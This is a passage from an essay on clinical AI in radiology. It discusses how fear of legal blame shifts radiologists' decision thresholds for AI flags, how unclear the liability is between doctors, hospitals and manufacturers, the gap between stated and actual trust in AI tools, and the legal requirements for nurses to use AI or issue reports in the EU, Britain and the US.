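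These percentages don't predict how often radiologists would lose in court, because a real jury hears witnesses, receives instructions from a judge and discusses its verdict. The comparison between the rows is more useful. Hindsight is also a problem, because the participants judged a single flag that turned out to be right, whereas a radiologist may have dismissed dozens of false ones in the same week. If only one flag in ten is real, most dismissals are correct, but patients whose flags were correctly dismissed have no reason to sue.

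Nobody yet knows how courts will divide the blame between doctor, hospital and manufacturer. In Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn*, one expert says the parties may blame one another and may already have shifted liability among themselves by contract. Michelle Mello of Stanford expects courts to cope, but only after a period of inconsistent decisions. Members of Britain's National AI Commission called the lack of clarity a significant blocker to adoption, according to its minutes.

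### How fear of blame changes a decision

If an AI flags 100 women, each with a 3% chance of cancer, recalling them all would find three cancers and cause 97 false alarms. A hospital that counts a missed cancer as 20 times as bad as a false alarm would prefer the reader to dismiss the flags, because finding three cancers would be worth only 60 false alarms.

The reader also has to consider the consequences of being sued. If fear of blame makes a missed cancer feel 60 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 20 times, recalling the women appears to bring a benefit of 180 for a harm of 97, and the reader recalls them all. This increase in *c* from 20 to 60 lowers the reader's threshold for a recall, 1/(1 + *c*), from 4.8% to 1.6%.

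This pressure applies to a professor as much as to a nurse. It would make either behave more like the partner Kasparov wants, at least when the AI raises a flag, because accepting the flag would be safer for them whether or not they thought it was right. Seniority could make the pressure stronger or weaker. A professor has more reputation to lose but can give expert reasons for dismissing a flag. A nurse may escape blame if a doctor signs the report, but if she signs it herself, a lawyer will ask why the hospital let her.

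Fear of blame doesn't always make people follow the AI. The radiologists in Stockholm and in GEMINI dismissed nearly all of the AI's extra flags. Those in Stockholm decided in pairs, which may make a dismissal feel safer. Accountability can even make people less willing to follow advice, depending on which mistake they expect to be punished for. It had this effect on the experienced IT workers, who worried about answering for advice they had accepted.

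The British Commission recognised a risk that clinicians will become a "liability sink", meaning they take the blame when AI goes wrong. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal cases, welcomed that recognition in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. She argues that clinicians shouldn't answer for risks they can't realistically manage. On that principle, if a hospital sets a threshold that produces nine false flags for every correct one, it should share responsibility when a reader dismisses a correct flag.

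### What radiologists say about trusting AI

Surveys may not show whether professors are more hostile to AI than their juniors, because people's answers can be far from what they do. In the 2026 survey on brain bleeds, hardly any radiologists said they trusted the tool when it contradicted their first impression, yet those in the German PRAIM study accepted nearly half of the alerts on mammograms that they had just called clear. The two groups used different tools for different diseases, so the gap doesn't measure how far radiologists' actions differ from their words, but it is too large to treat stated trust as a guide to behaviour, or the reverse.

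A question about trust also leaves out the circumstances that shape a decision, such as how suspicious the image looks or how often the tool has been wrong that week. Some people may give the answer that sounds responsible. Radiologists in Gaube's study rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but still followed it.

If a survey found that professors trusted AI less than residents did, it would not show that professors overrode it more often, let alone that their overrides were wrong.

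### What Kasparov's nurse would need

The legal answer depends on whether the nurse only works with the AI or also issues the report:

| | Nurse works with the AI, a doctor signs | Nurse issues the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU | No change of law; training in the tool | Depends on national law, which the AI Act doesn't override |
| Great Britain | No change of law; training in the tool | For X-rays and CT, no change of law, but full training in reporting and the employer's authorisation |
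| United States | No change of law; training in the tool | For mammograms, a change of federal law; for other images, usually a change of state law, unless she is a nurse practitioner whose licence covers them |

The training in the last column is substantial. A British nurse who completed it would be qualified to read the relevant images, and so would have more than the "decent knowledge" Kasparov had in mind. The arrangement in the middle column is much easier to set up, but the doctor who signs the report can still challenge the AI's output.
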